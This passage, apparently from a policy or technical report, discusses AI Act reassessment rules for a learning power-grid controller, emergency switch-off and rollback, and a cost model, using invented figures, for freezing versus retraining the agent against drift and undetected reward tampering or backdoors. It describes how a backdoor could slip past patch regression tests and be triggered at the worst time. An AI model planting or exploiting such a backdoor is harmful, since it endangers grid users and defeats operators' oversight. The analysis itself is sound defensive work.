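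Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as one. A provider could therefore describe a retraining procedure in advance, with fixed reward code, a fixed list of actions and the tests that each new version must pass. It is less clear whether this exemption covers an agent that is frozen in use and retrained offline, so the provider should ask the authorities before relying on it.

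The exemption for older systems gives operators a worse incentive. An agent already in use on 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. An operator that discovers a weakness might prefer a small patch to a proper redesign, because the redesign would bring the whole system under the Act.

Operators can avoid much of the delay by approving an emergency response in advance. Staff should be able to switch the agent off, return to an earlier approved version or hand over to a conventional controller without asking permission, because all three options have already passed their tests. If the earlier version has the same weakness, only switching off or handing over will help. The US rule that lets operators limit a risk while a patch is pending follows the same idea.

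A fix to the surrounding software shouldn't require a full assessment of the policy either. If the operator patches a software library, staff can feed the agent the same 10,000 recorded observations before and after the patch and check that every action is the same. This test is good for catching accidental changes, but it could miss a backdoor hidden in the patch.

### Choosing between a frozen and a retrained controller

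Consider an operator that can keep its agent frozen for a year, retrain it every three months or retrain it every month. As the grid changes, a frozen agent gradually gets worse. Suppose the share of simulated weeks that end in a blackout rises by 0.1 percentage points each month after training. Suppose also that staff have a 1% chance of missing tampering in each training run, and that a tampered policy fails in an extra 5% of weeks. All of these figures are invented. The expected number of extra failed weeks per year is

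$$E = 52\,\bar d + n\,q\,w\,h$$

where $\bar d$ is the average rise in the failure rate due to ageing, $n$ is the number of training runs per year, $q$ is the chance of missing tampering in each run, $w$ is how many weeks the tampering lasts and $h$ is the extra failure rate it causes.

The answer depends heavily on $w$. If someone altered the reward only once, the next clean training run removes the damage. If the source remains, perhaps as a malicious software package, every later version has the same fault until staff find the source. The table uses an assumed detection time of 300 days, or about 43 weeks, which is how long the intruders at Littleton went unnoticed.

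| | Ageing alone | Total if the tampering happens once | Total if its source remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen for a year | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Retrained every three months | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Retrained every month | 0 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Monthly retraining works best against a single act of tampering because it soon replaces the bad policy. If the source of the tampering remains, retraining every three months is better because it prevents most of the harm from the policy becoming outdated, with a third as many training runs. The frozen controller performs worst in both cases, mainly because this grid changes quickly.

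On a grid that changes ten times more slowly, the frozen controller's total falls to 0.05. That is better than either retraining schedule if the source of the tampering remains, and only slightly worse than both if the tampering happens once. The formula treats every failed week as equally bad, but an attacker with a backdoor could trigger it on the worst evening of the winter, which strengthens the case for fewer training runs. However, a frozen policy gives someone who has stolen its parameters more time to prepare, though changing the parameters offers limited protection when attacks transfer between agents.

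The operator can measure how quickly a frozen agent becomes outdated by running it on recent demand and the current network model, but the operator can't confidently estimate its own chance of missing tampering. It is therefore sensible to keep the controller frozen by default and test it this way every month. If the agent falls below its pass mark, or the network is about to gain a major line or power station, staff should train a replacement on an isolated machine and test it as thoroughly as an agent from a new supplier.
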